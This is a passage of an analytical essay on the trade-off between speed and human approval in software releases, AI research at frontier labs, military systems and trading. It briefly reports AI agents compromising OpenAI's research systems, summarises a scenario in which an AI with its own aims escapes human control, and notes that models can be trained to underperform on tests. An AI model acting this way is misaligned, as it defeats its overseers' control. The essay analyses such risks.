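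CrowdStrike had reason to hurry because attackers keep changing their methods. It let customers delay new versions of the main program, but it sent these small files to everyone at once. A mistake in its automatic checker let the faulty file through. In a staged release, a company sends an update to a few machines first and continues only if they keep working. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 per cent of the affected machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 of them would have crashed.

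A staged release does not need human approval, since a program can count the crashes and stop the release. Google releases new versions of its Chrome browser in roughly this way, over several days or weeks, and Chrome installs most updates without asking its users. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for its small files after the failure.

The remaining 99 per cent of customers would have received the file two hours late. That delay hurts a company that faces the new attack during those two hours, since intruders can spread in minutes. But for most updates, few customers will face the attack in that time, while a faulty file can disable every customer at once.

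Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made a similar mistake during the rush to protect sites from the React flaw. It released its first protective change gradually. On 5 December 2025 it made a second change, through a system that reaches all its servers within seconds. This exposed a hidden fault, and sites accounting for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes. The second change only switched off an internal testing tool, so Cloudflare had little to gain from making it everywhere at once.

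### How much AI research AI does

Companies that build AI may have a stronger reason than others to drop human approval, because each improvement can help them make the next one faster. They have begun to publish figures on how much of their research they delegate to AI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's researchers now hand many of their tasks to agents. According to The Rundown AI's summary of the results, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices may explain part of the improvement.

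Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25 per cent of the time on difficult code that runs finished models. A laboratory could therefore let agents monitor its training runs and still have people review every line of that code.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. To "lead" a task, Claude must complete most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how long people would spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

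So the 26 per cent includes a lot of work that still went through human approval. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken data system, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. If the repair would have taken the engineer a day and the engineer answered in ten minutes, Anthropic gained nearly all the benefit of delegation while keeping the approval step.

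The delegation appears to be speeding up research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. News reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) rounded this to twice the pace of a year before.

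*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders cannot check METR's judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

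### What slows AI research down

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports the same problem. This is the strongest evidence from the AI labs for the argument that human approval causes delay, because writing code became much faster and reviewing it did not.

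Anthropic would not necessarily gain by dropping the review, because a reviewer who finds a fault saves the time it would have wasted later. At OpenAI, 54 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks failed when nobody stepped in, so a laboratory that accepted all such work unread would have a lot to repair. Anthropic could instead use another AI to look for faults, or have people read only the code that could do the most harm.

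People spend much of their time with agents on things other than approval. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, says that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed a person to answer a question or correct the agent's course at least once. Removing a person who only signs a form saves time, but removing someone whose corrections the agent needs makes the task fail.

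Experiments also take time and need expensive chips. When Forethought, a research organisation, asked AI researchers what would limit progress if skilled labour became abundant, most named the time needed to run experiments. One of them, quoted in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, pointed out that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. If an experiment has to wait two days for chips, a manager can spend those two days reviewing it without adding any delay.

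OpenAI's records from the summer of 2026 show that when the company restricted work on some models, its researchers used more chips for others. On 20 July, after its agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it moved its Astra model to more secure systems. During the following week, the chips assigned to models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2 per cent, but increased use for other models offset about 85 per cent of that fall.

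So most of the chips stayed busy while the restricted work slowed down. An approval step for one project might likewise delay that project but slow the laboratory much less overall, as long as other useful experiments are ready to run. However, the figures measure chip use rather than discoveries, and the experiments that replaced the restricted work may have been less valuable.

The agents' poor judgement also limits speed, and dropping an approval step would not improve it. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement. They sampled some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people. This may be changing, because the researchers also said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

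Faster coding does little to relieve such a limit. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much Anthropic's rising code output had sped up its research. One commenter on the analysis said that easily produced code lets a team test more product ideas, but that good ones turn up about as often as before. If people spend half their time on work other than coding, and neither more code nor AI can replace that work, even instant coding can at most double a team's useful output.

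METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration so far. This counts against the strict view that computing power alone determines the pace of progress. But most of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where judgement about what to try matters least.

Approval is therefore one of several limits at these companies, and already a serious one for code. OpenAI says people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what its agents wrote. Such decisions are rare compared with code changes, so a company can leave them to people without losing much time, even if it automates most of the others.

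### The race in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes what could happen if most of these limits disappeared. By the middle of 2027, researchers at the leading American company wake each morning to find their AI systems have made a week's progress overnight. People can no longer follow the work in detail. The company then finds signs that its newest system has aims of its own, while a Chinese rival is only about two months behind.

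In one ending, the company keeps using the system and humanity loses control. In the other, the company slows down and replaces the system with models people can understand better. It can do this partly because the government gives it the computing power of its American competitors. So even in this scenario, a laboratory that puts people back in charge doesn't have to lose if it has some other advantage.

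Suppose two laboratories work at the same pace, except that the leader spends a share *h* of its time waiting for approval. If the leader is 60 days of work ahead, its rival catches up after 60/h days. That is 1,200 days, more than three years, if *h* is 5 per cent, and about 118 days if *h* is 51 per cent. The rival would catch up sooner if better AI speeds up research, because its extra progress would help it make more, and later if its unreviewed work contained more mistakes.

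AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* later defended the scenario against two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly because people are cautious about using it where mistakes are serious. It replies that their argument considers only the most careful users, and that "the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive". AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own systems, so caution in hospitals and courts would not slow them.

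This reply is convincing about who will adopt AI first. It shows that others need to follow only if the boldest users succeed, and a company that removes its checks too early may simply release more faulty work. A company can also adopt AI aggressively while keeping people in charge of important decisions, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they do.

The agents of 2026 are also much less capable than those in the scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario's projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The measure was the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes 80 per cent of the time. The scenario's projections were more than 100 times too high for both companies. By Naam's numbers, that length was about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

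If agents are reliable only on tasks as short as this, people need to stay closely involved whatever their rivals do. Naam acknowledges that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be further ahead. The figure measures agents in autumn 2026, and OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks had more than doubled since March.

### Proposals to pace the race

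Leaders of these companies have asked for a slower race. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a laboratory could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than give up human control.

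Under this proposal, all the laboratories in the agreement would stop work for human review at the same few points, instead of having people approve every step. In the calculation above, the rival catches up because only the leader waits. If both wait equally, the lead stays the same however long the review takes. The reviews would still postpone the benefits of better AI, and a laboratory outside the agreement could catch up.

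The laboratories would need a common measure of ability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random between ten words. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss.

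Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that laboratories must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, and called loss an excellent research tool. But he argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and stressed that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

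The omission matters because laboratories use reinforcement learning after the first stage of training to make models more capable, including at writing code and solving scientific problems. A laboratory could stop the first stage just short of the limit, use the rest of its chips for reinforcement learning, and end up with a much more capable model without ever exceeding the limit. OpenAI's researchers moved chips to other models in August, which suggests how easily this could happen. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to computing power when new controls restrict its use.

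A limit on total computing power would be harder to avoid in this way, but it would treat wasteful and efficient laboratories alike. Tests of what finished models can do would include the effects of reinforcement learning, though a developer can train a model to do well, or badly, on a known test. A combination of these measures would be harder to cheat than any one alone. Outsiders would also need access to check the numbers, and Anthropic's decision to withhold METR's best evidence shows that competitors have a reason to resist this.

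One company can still slow down a little by itself. OpenAI paused for two weeks in the summer, and its Astra models were still the first to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network a few months later. A laboratory that stopped for a year while others continued would be taking a much larger risk. Anthropic has called for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide that each side could verify, which would let a laboratory wait without having to trust its rivals.

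## Short warning times in war

Delay can kill people in war, so premise 1 of the argument, that delay does harm, is rarely in doubt there. But the time available to decide varies enormously. A ship's crew may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile. A president may have a few minutes to respond to a warning of nuclear attack. A general planning a campaign has hours, weeks or months. People who call for faster military decisions often cite missile defence, although few other decisions in war are so urgent or so simple.

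### Missiles that arrive in seconds

The curve of the Earth hides a missile that flies just above the waves. A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile at a height of five metres only when it is within about 28 km. The missile covers that distance in about 90 seconds at close to the speed of sound, or about 30 seconds at three times that speed. The crew must identify the missile, aim and fire in that time, and may need a second shot.

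Many warships therefore carry defences that can fire without waiting for approval. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, describes similar systems that protect armoured vehicles from rockets. A person is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot fire until the person agrees, and "on the loop" if it will fire unless the person stops it. Automatic defences usually put the crew on the loop.

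Two disasters in the Persian Gulf show that neither arrangement is inherently safe. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors while its automatic gun was on standby. In July 1988 the captain of the American cruiser *Vincennes* approved an attack on what turned out to be an Iranian airliner, and 290 people died. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

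### The Patriot shootdowns

The American Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded skies, where mistakes are more likely, and the United States Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for operators to manage every step.

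Crews faced the same problem when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. According to the slides, a missed missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missed missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill two, firing saves lives on average when the chance that the target is a missile is above about one in 500.

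The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American defence department, found that Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none of the missiles caused any damage. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, so Patriot shot down only one aircraft per 20,500 sorties. But because there were so few enemy missiles, these two mistakes made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements.

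The first aircraft, a British Tornado, was descending towards its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March. A Patriot crew's radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic request for identification but got no answer, most likely because a power failure had silenced the aircraft's equipment. The crew fired in self-defence.

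According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. If they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry also found faults unrelated to the time available. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, when it should have been based on those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could see little of the wider air traffic. They also lacked the codes for a second method of identification.

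American investigators put more weight on the Tornado's own equipment. They concluded, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), that the equipment's failure led the Patriot system to misidentify the aircraft, and that the Patriot crew had followed the rules.

Commanders then added an approval step by telling units to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but would not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the missile hit an American Navy F/A-18.

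A person took part in both decisions, so these cases don't directly compare people with machines. The Army had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system "without question", a phrase Hawley quotes from Army culture at the time. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Requiring such a crew's approval adds delay but few of the benefits of human review.

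After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot crews to get its approval for every shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley thinks the rule took Patriot out of the fight, and it did no harm only because no more missiles came. Allowing automatic fire only at ballistic missiles would not have saved the F/A-18, because the system had reported a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Corridors and a narrower definition of the threat add no delay, because people can settle them before the fighting starts.

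### When each side fears the other will strike first

Missile defence destroys an attack already on its way. The leader of a nuclear power may also have to decide whether to launch an attack, with little idea of what the other side is about to do. A simple game shows how speed affects that decision.

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to strike or wait, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows how much one of them loses in each case.

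| | Other side waits | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | b |
| Strike | a | m |

Striking first costs *a*, mostly because the other side retaliates. Suffering the first strike costs *b*, and if both strike, each loses *m*. Let *p* be the chance that the other side strikes. Waiting then costs pb on average, and striking costs (1 − p)a + pm. Striking is the better choice when

p > a/(a + b − m)

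| Situation | a | b | m | Strike if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attack | 80 | 100 | 90 | 89% |
| Fast attack | 20 | 100 | 60 | 33% |
| Retaliation certain and complete | 100 | 100 | 100 | never |

A fast attack can destroy many of the enemy's weapons before the enemy launches them, so the attacker suffers less retaliation and *a* falls from 80 to 20. If both sides strike, each destroys some of the weapons aimed at it, so *m* falls too. A country that would have struck only if it was almost sure of an attack now strikes when it thinks the chance is better than one in three.

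In the race between two firms for a fixed prize, speed was the better choice whatever the rival did. Here, each side does best to wait if it is sure that the other will wait. But if each puts the chance of an attack at 25 per cent and a border clash raises that estimate to 35, both will strike, even though neither wanted a war. Each may be even more afraid because it knows that the other is making the same calculation. Schelling described this in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

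Automation can make peace more stable if it makes full retaliation certain whatever happens to a country's leaders, because an enemy then gains nothing by striking first. Missiles hidden in submarines can have the same effect without automation, because an attacker cannot find and destroy them all.

### A machine that let leaders wait

The Soviet Union built a system of this kind, called Perimeter, and put it into service in 1985. *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, describes how it worked. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis. It would monitor sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether it could still reach the military command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, it would pass the power to launch to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch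 orders to the remaining missiles.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and warns that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The precedent is only partial because, by Hoffman's account, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it, and officers in a bunker still had to act.

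Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, later said that it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. Many of them feared that American missiles could destroy their command posts within minutes. They delegated the decision to retaliate after an attack so that they could be confident retaliation would happen, and would have less reason to rush a launch on a doubtful warning.

Perimeter could do little to deter the United States because the Soviet Union kept it secret. There is some evidence that a system the other side knew about would deter better. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because automation reduces human control. The experiments were surveys about imaginary crises, so they show what people find believable but not how a government would behave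 under threat.

### False alarms

Perimeter was designed to react to explosions. A system that launched on a warning alone would be far more dangerous, because warnings are sometimes false.

The losses in the game also apply to a leader who has just received a warning. A leader who launches at once loses *m* if the attack is real and *a* if it is not. A leader who waits loses *b* if the attack is real and nothing if it is not. Suppose that, on any day of a crisis, a real attack and a false alarm each have a one in 1,000 chance of happening. If the system never misses an attack, an alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being true. The leader should then launch at once under the fast-attack numbers but wait under the slow-attack numbers.

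Now suppose that ground radar, which would detect 95 per cent of real attacks, can check for missiles ten minutes later. If it shows nothing, the chance that the attack is real falls from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent, and waiting is the better choice with either set of numbers. A program that launched at the first alarm would have acted before the radar result was available.

In 1979, waiting before responding gave American officers time to identify a false alarm. On 9 November, screens at the North American air defence headquarters and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system.

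The World Economic Forum (2018) describes a Soviet false alarm on 26 September 1983. Just after midnight, a siren sounded in a bunker and the word "Launch" flashed on a screen. The satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar found nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from clouds.

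Petrov had no power to launch missiles, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Past alarms are also a biased sample, since an alarm that nobody corrected might have started a nuclear war. Still, in both cases people used the time to compare the warning with other evidence. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, but one from a submarine near the coast may take less than half as long. A leader with so little time might have to decide before the radar could show whether the attack was real.

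### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear powers now say that people will control their weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) lists statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea. The American promise is among the most specific. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a person in the loop "in all cases" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Russia said only that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role.

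In November 2026, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, including those that don't concern nuclear weapons. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that neither country should launch a "major military operation" unless a person is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, reports that the two governments have not released a text or explained how they would enforce the agreement.

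None of these promises is a treaty that others can check. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disown the idea of AI launching nuclear weapons but have not formally committed to renouncing it. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, adds that states have not agreed on what "human control" means. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

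A promise to keep a person in the loop does not give that person more time. The Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado followed its rules, but it had only one minute to act and its screen was misleading. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the promise necessary but insufficient because AI may shorten the time for judgement, leave good options off a leader's list, or present a wrong conclusion with great confidence. Kimball proposes that nuclear powers agree on automatic "firebreaks" to stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear war, and that they give up plans for prompt retaliation. Dropping those plans would give leaders time to check a warning, if enough of their weapons could survive an attack.

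### Faster command

Most military decisions allow more time than this, and the case for speeding them up usually starts with John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and air force colonel. Boyd described fighting as a cycle, often called the OODA loop, in which each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A side that completes the cycle faster can change the situation before its opponent's response arrives. In the formula for out-of-date information, this increases *k*, the rate at which the opponent's knowledge loses its value. Boyd particularly emphasized orientation, or making sense of what one sees, so speed was only part of his idea.

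The American defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, made speed official policy in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026. The memorandum says that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The last claim is premise 4, that the loss from delay exceeds the risk of delegating, but the memorandum gives no estimate of either.

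The memorandum is mostly about how fast the armed forces adopt AI. It calls for the newest models within 30 days of their public release and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. One of its projects will develop AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. But it does not say that weapons may fire without human approval. An army could update its software every month and still require a person to approve every shot.

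Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes some Chinese military writers who expect AI-driven combat to eventually become too fast for human commanders to follow, so that machines will have to make most decisions. Their essays are not official doctrine. In a November 2025 paper quoted by the Arms Control Association, the Chinese government insisted that people must take ultimate responsibility and keep weapons under human control.

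Amdahl's law applies to military operations because the time saved by faster decisions is limited by how long it takes to carry them out. If AI cuts a division's planning from 12 hours to one but the move takes 48, the total falls by only 18 per cent. If an artillery unit waits ten minutes for approval and needs two minutes to fire, cutting the wait to one minute reduces the total from 12 minutes to three. Faster decisions therefore help the small, frequent actions of a war more than the large movements that decide a campaign.

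Judgement is harder to speed up than prediction. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay treat AI as a way to make prediction easier. A decision also needs good data and a judgement about which outcomes matter, and both become more valuable as prediction gets easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to do well at tasks such as logistics, where data are plentiful and the aim is clear, but badly at strategy, where situations are rare, enemies corrupt the data and leaders disagree about what they want. They wrote before AI agents could plan and carry out long tasks, so their view of what machines can do is dated. But even a better model can't be used to decide how many lives a city is worth until someone has settled what the government values.

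Michael Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) raises a different objection. If autonomous weapons let one side win very quickly, countries that fear a sudden defeat have a reason to attack first. A faster army can therefore make its own country less safe, even when the weapons are conventional. Horowitz also saw a reason for restraint, since commanders want weapons they can rely on and control. That reason weakens if they come to believe they will lose without automation.

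### A war game with machines on both sides

There has been no war between two large, highly automated armed forces, so researchers have used games. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND described a game set in a future East Asia. China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had many autonomous systems, and players could choose how much freedom to give them.

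According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of a wargame, China left many decisions to AI but used crewed ships and submarines. The United States and Japan kept most decisions with people but relied more on uncrewed vehicles. They first held an exercise near disputed islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic, and China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleet, the fleet withdrew, and China declared victory.

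RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. It considered human decisions combined with uncrewed vehicles safest, because people can pause and losing a machine gives less reason for revenge. But that combination left the initiative to China, which gives premise 3 some support.

However, a single game is weak evidence. The two sides differed both in who made the decisions and in who was on board, so it is impossible to separate the effects of these two differences. The machines were imaginary and did what the participants expected of them. The first deaths also followed a deliberate human decision to sink the submarine, so the game is a poor illustration of the fear of a "flash war", set out in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, in which automated forces escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. Above all, the players lacked an understanding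 of what the other side's machines were doing.

Governments could reduce that problem without slowing any weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which countries would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. The proposal is modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which helped the American and Soviet navies avoid dangerous encounters.

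### Drones that lose their operators

In Ukraine, jamming often stops human approval from reaching the weapon, however quickly the operator decides. An operator usually steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, and jammers near the target drown out the radio signal. If a drone flies at 20 metres a second and loses contact 500 metres from its target, it flies the last 25 seconds without human control.

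One solution is to automate the final approach. The operator marks a target while the link still works, and software on the drone then tracks the target and steers towards it. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar reported that such guidance raises the chance of a hit from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about seven drones for each hit without the software and fewer than two with it. The figures come from people involved in the war, not from controlled trials, but even half that improvement would put strong pressure on a rival to adopt the software too.

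The other solution keeps the operator in control by connecting them to the drone through a thin optical fibre, which the drone unwinds as it flies. Radio jammers cannot affect the fibre, and by 2025 both armies were flying many of these drones. The fibre adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break. But it lets a person call off an attack until the last moment, so automation is not the only option even under heavy jamming.

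The software that Bondar describes takes over the steering, but a person chooses the target. The drone arrives 25 seconds after the operator's approval, a delay that rarely matters unless a civilian walks up to the target. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at air bases deep inside Russia with drones launched from lorries. The service said drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route. The bombers were parked, so the attackers could choose them well in advance.

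Moving targets are harder than fixed ones to attack through jamming. A drone that flies 40 km through jamming at 100 km an hour is out of contact for 24 minutes. A fuel depot will still be there when the drone arrives, but a truck may have left, and the drone would have to find another target by itself or turn back. Commanders can limit the choice beforehand, for instance by allowing attacks only on armoured vehicles within a marked area. They then depend on the drone to tell an armoured vehicle from a tractor, and nobody can correct it if it is wrong.

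## What fast mistakes cost

A drone that has lost its radio link will carry a mistake through to the end, because nobody can call it back. Most delegates stay within reach, but people still need time to notice that something is wrong and stop it. If the damage builds up steadily, the basic sum is

loss = damage per minute × minutes until someone stops the delegate

Those minutes consist of the same three lags as any other response, so a firm that delegates to save time still depends on how quickly people respond when the delegate fails. The delegation threshold compared average errors, so a delegate can look safe by that measure even if its owner cannot stop it quickly.

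### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. The firm first put the loss at $440 million, but the American securities regulator, the SEC, gave the higher figure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

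The trouble began with old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The old code used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old code, so when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started running the old code. With no working counter to stop it, the server sent out millions of orders for 212 small customer orders, and bought and sold 397 million shares.

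Knight had several chances to prevent this without slowing its trading. A second technician could have checked the installation. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old code, but nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Knight did install the new code in stages, a precaution that CrowdStrike skipped with its faulty update. Staging didn't help because the fault was on the one server that the new code never reached.

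Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but the firm spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong while the router kept trading. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. At one point, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then failed in the same way as the eighth.

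An automatic limit would have been much faster. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, or almost $2.5 million for every second of the 45 minutes. At that pace, the account would have reached its limit in about a second, and the loss would have been around $140,000.

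Whether it is worth delegating decisions to software can depend on how quickly people can stop it. Suppose speed earns a trading firm an extra $25 million a year, but its software fails as badly as Knight Capital's once every ten years on average.

| Time taken to stop the software | Loss from one failure | Average loss per year | Yearly gain from speed, after losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $1 million | $24 million |
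| 10 minutes | $100 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| 25 minutes | $250 million | $25 million | 0 |
| 45 minutes | $450 million | $45 million | −$20 million |

Premise 4, that the loss from delay exceeds the risk of delegating, is true here only if the firm can stop its software within 25 minutes. If a new version trades ten times as fast and does ten times as much damage per minute, that limit falls to two and a half minutes, unless the new version also earns more. The averages also understate the risk of delegating, because a firm that loses $450 million in one morning may not survive to earn the profits of good years. Knight needed $400 million from outside investors within a week, and the following year it combined with a rival, Getco.

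### Programs that react to one another

Knight could at least have switched off the program that was doing the damage. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the main programs involved did what their owners had set them to do, yet American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

The official report by staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the futures regulator, starts with a fund manager who wanted protection against falling prices. At 2:32 p.m. the manager began selling about $4.1 billion of E-Minis (75,000 contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index). The selling program aimed for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders bought for about nine minutes, then sold aggressively for three. For the next minute and a half they mostly passed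 contracts back and forth among themselves.

The selling program sold more when trading was heavy, as if high volume meant that it was safe to do so. For example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then trade contracts among themselves until volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the program sells 4,500, even though no new buyers want to keep them.

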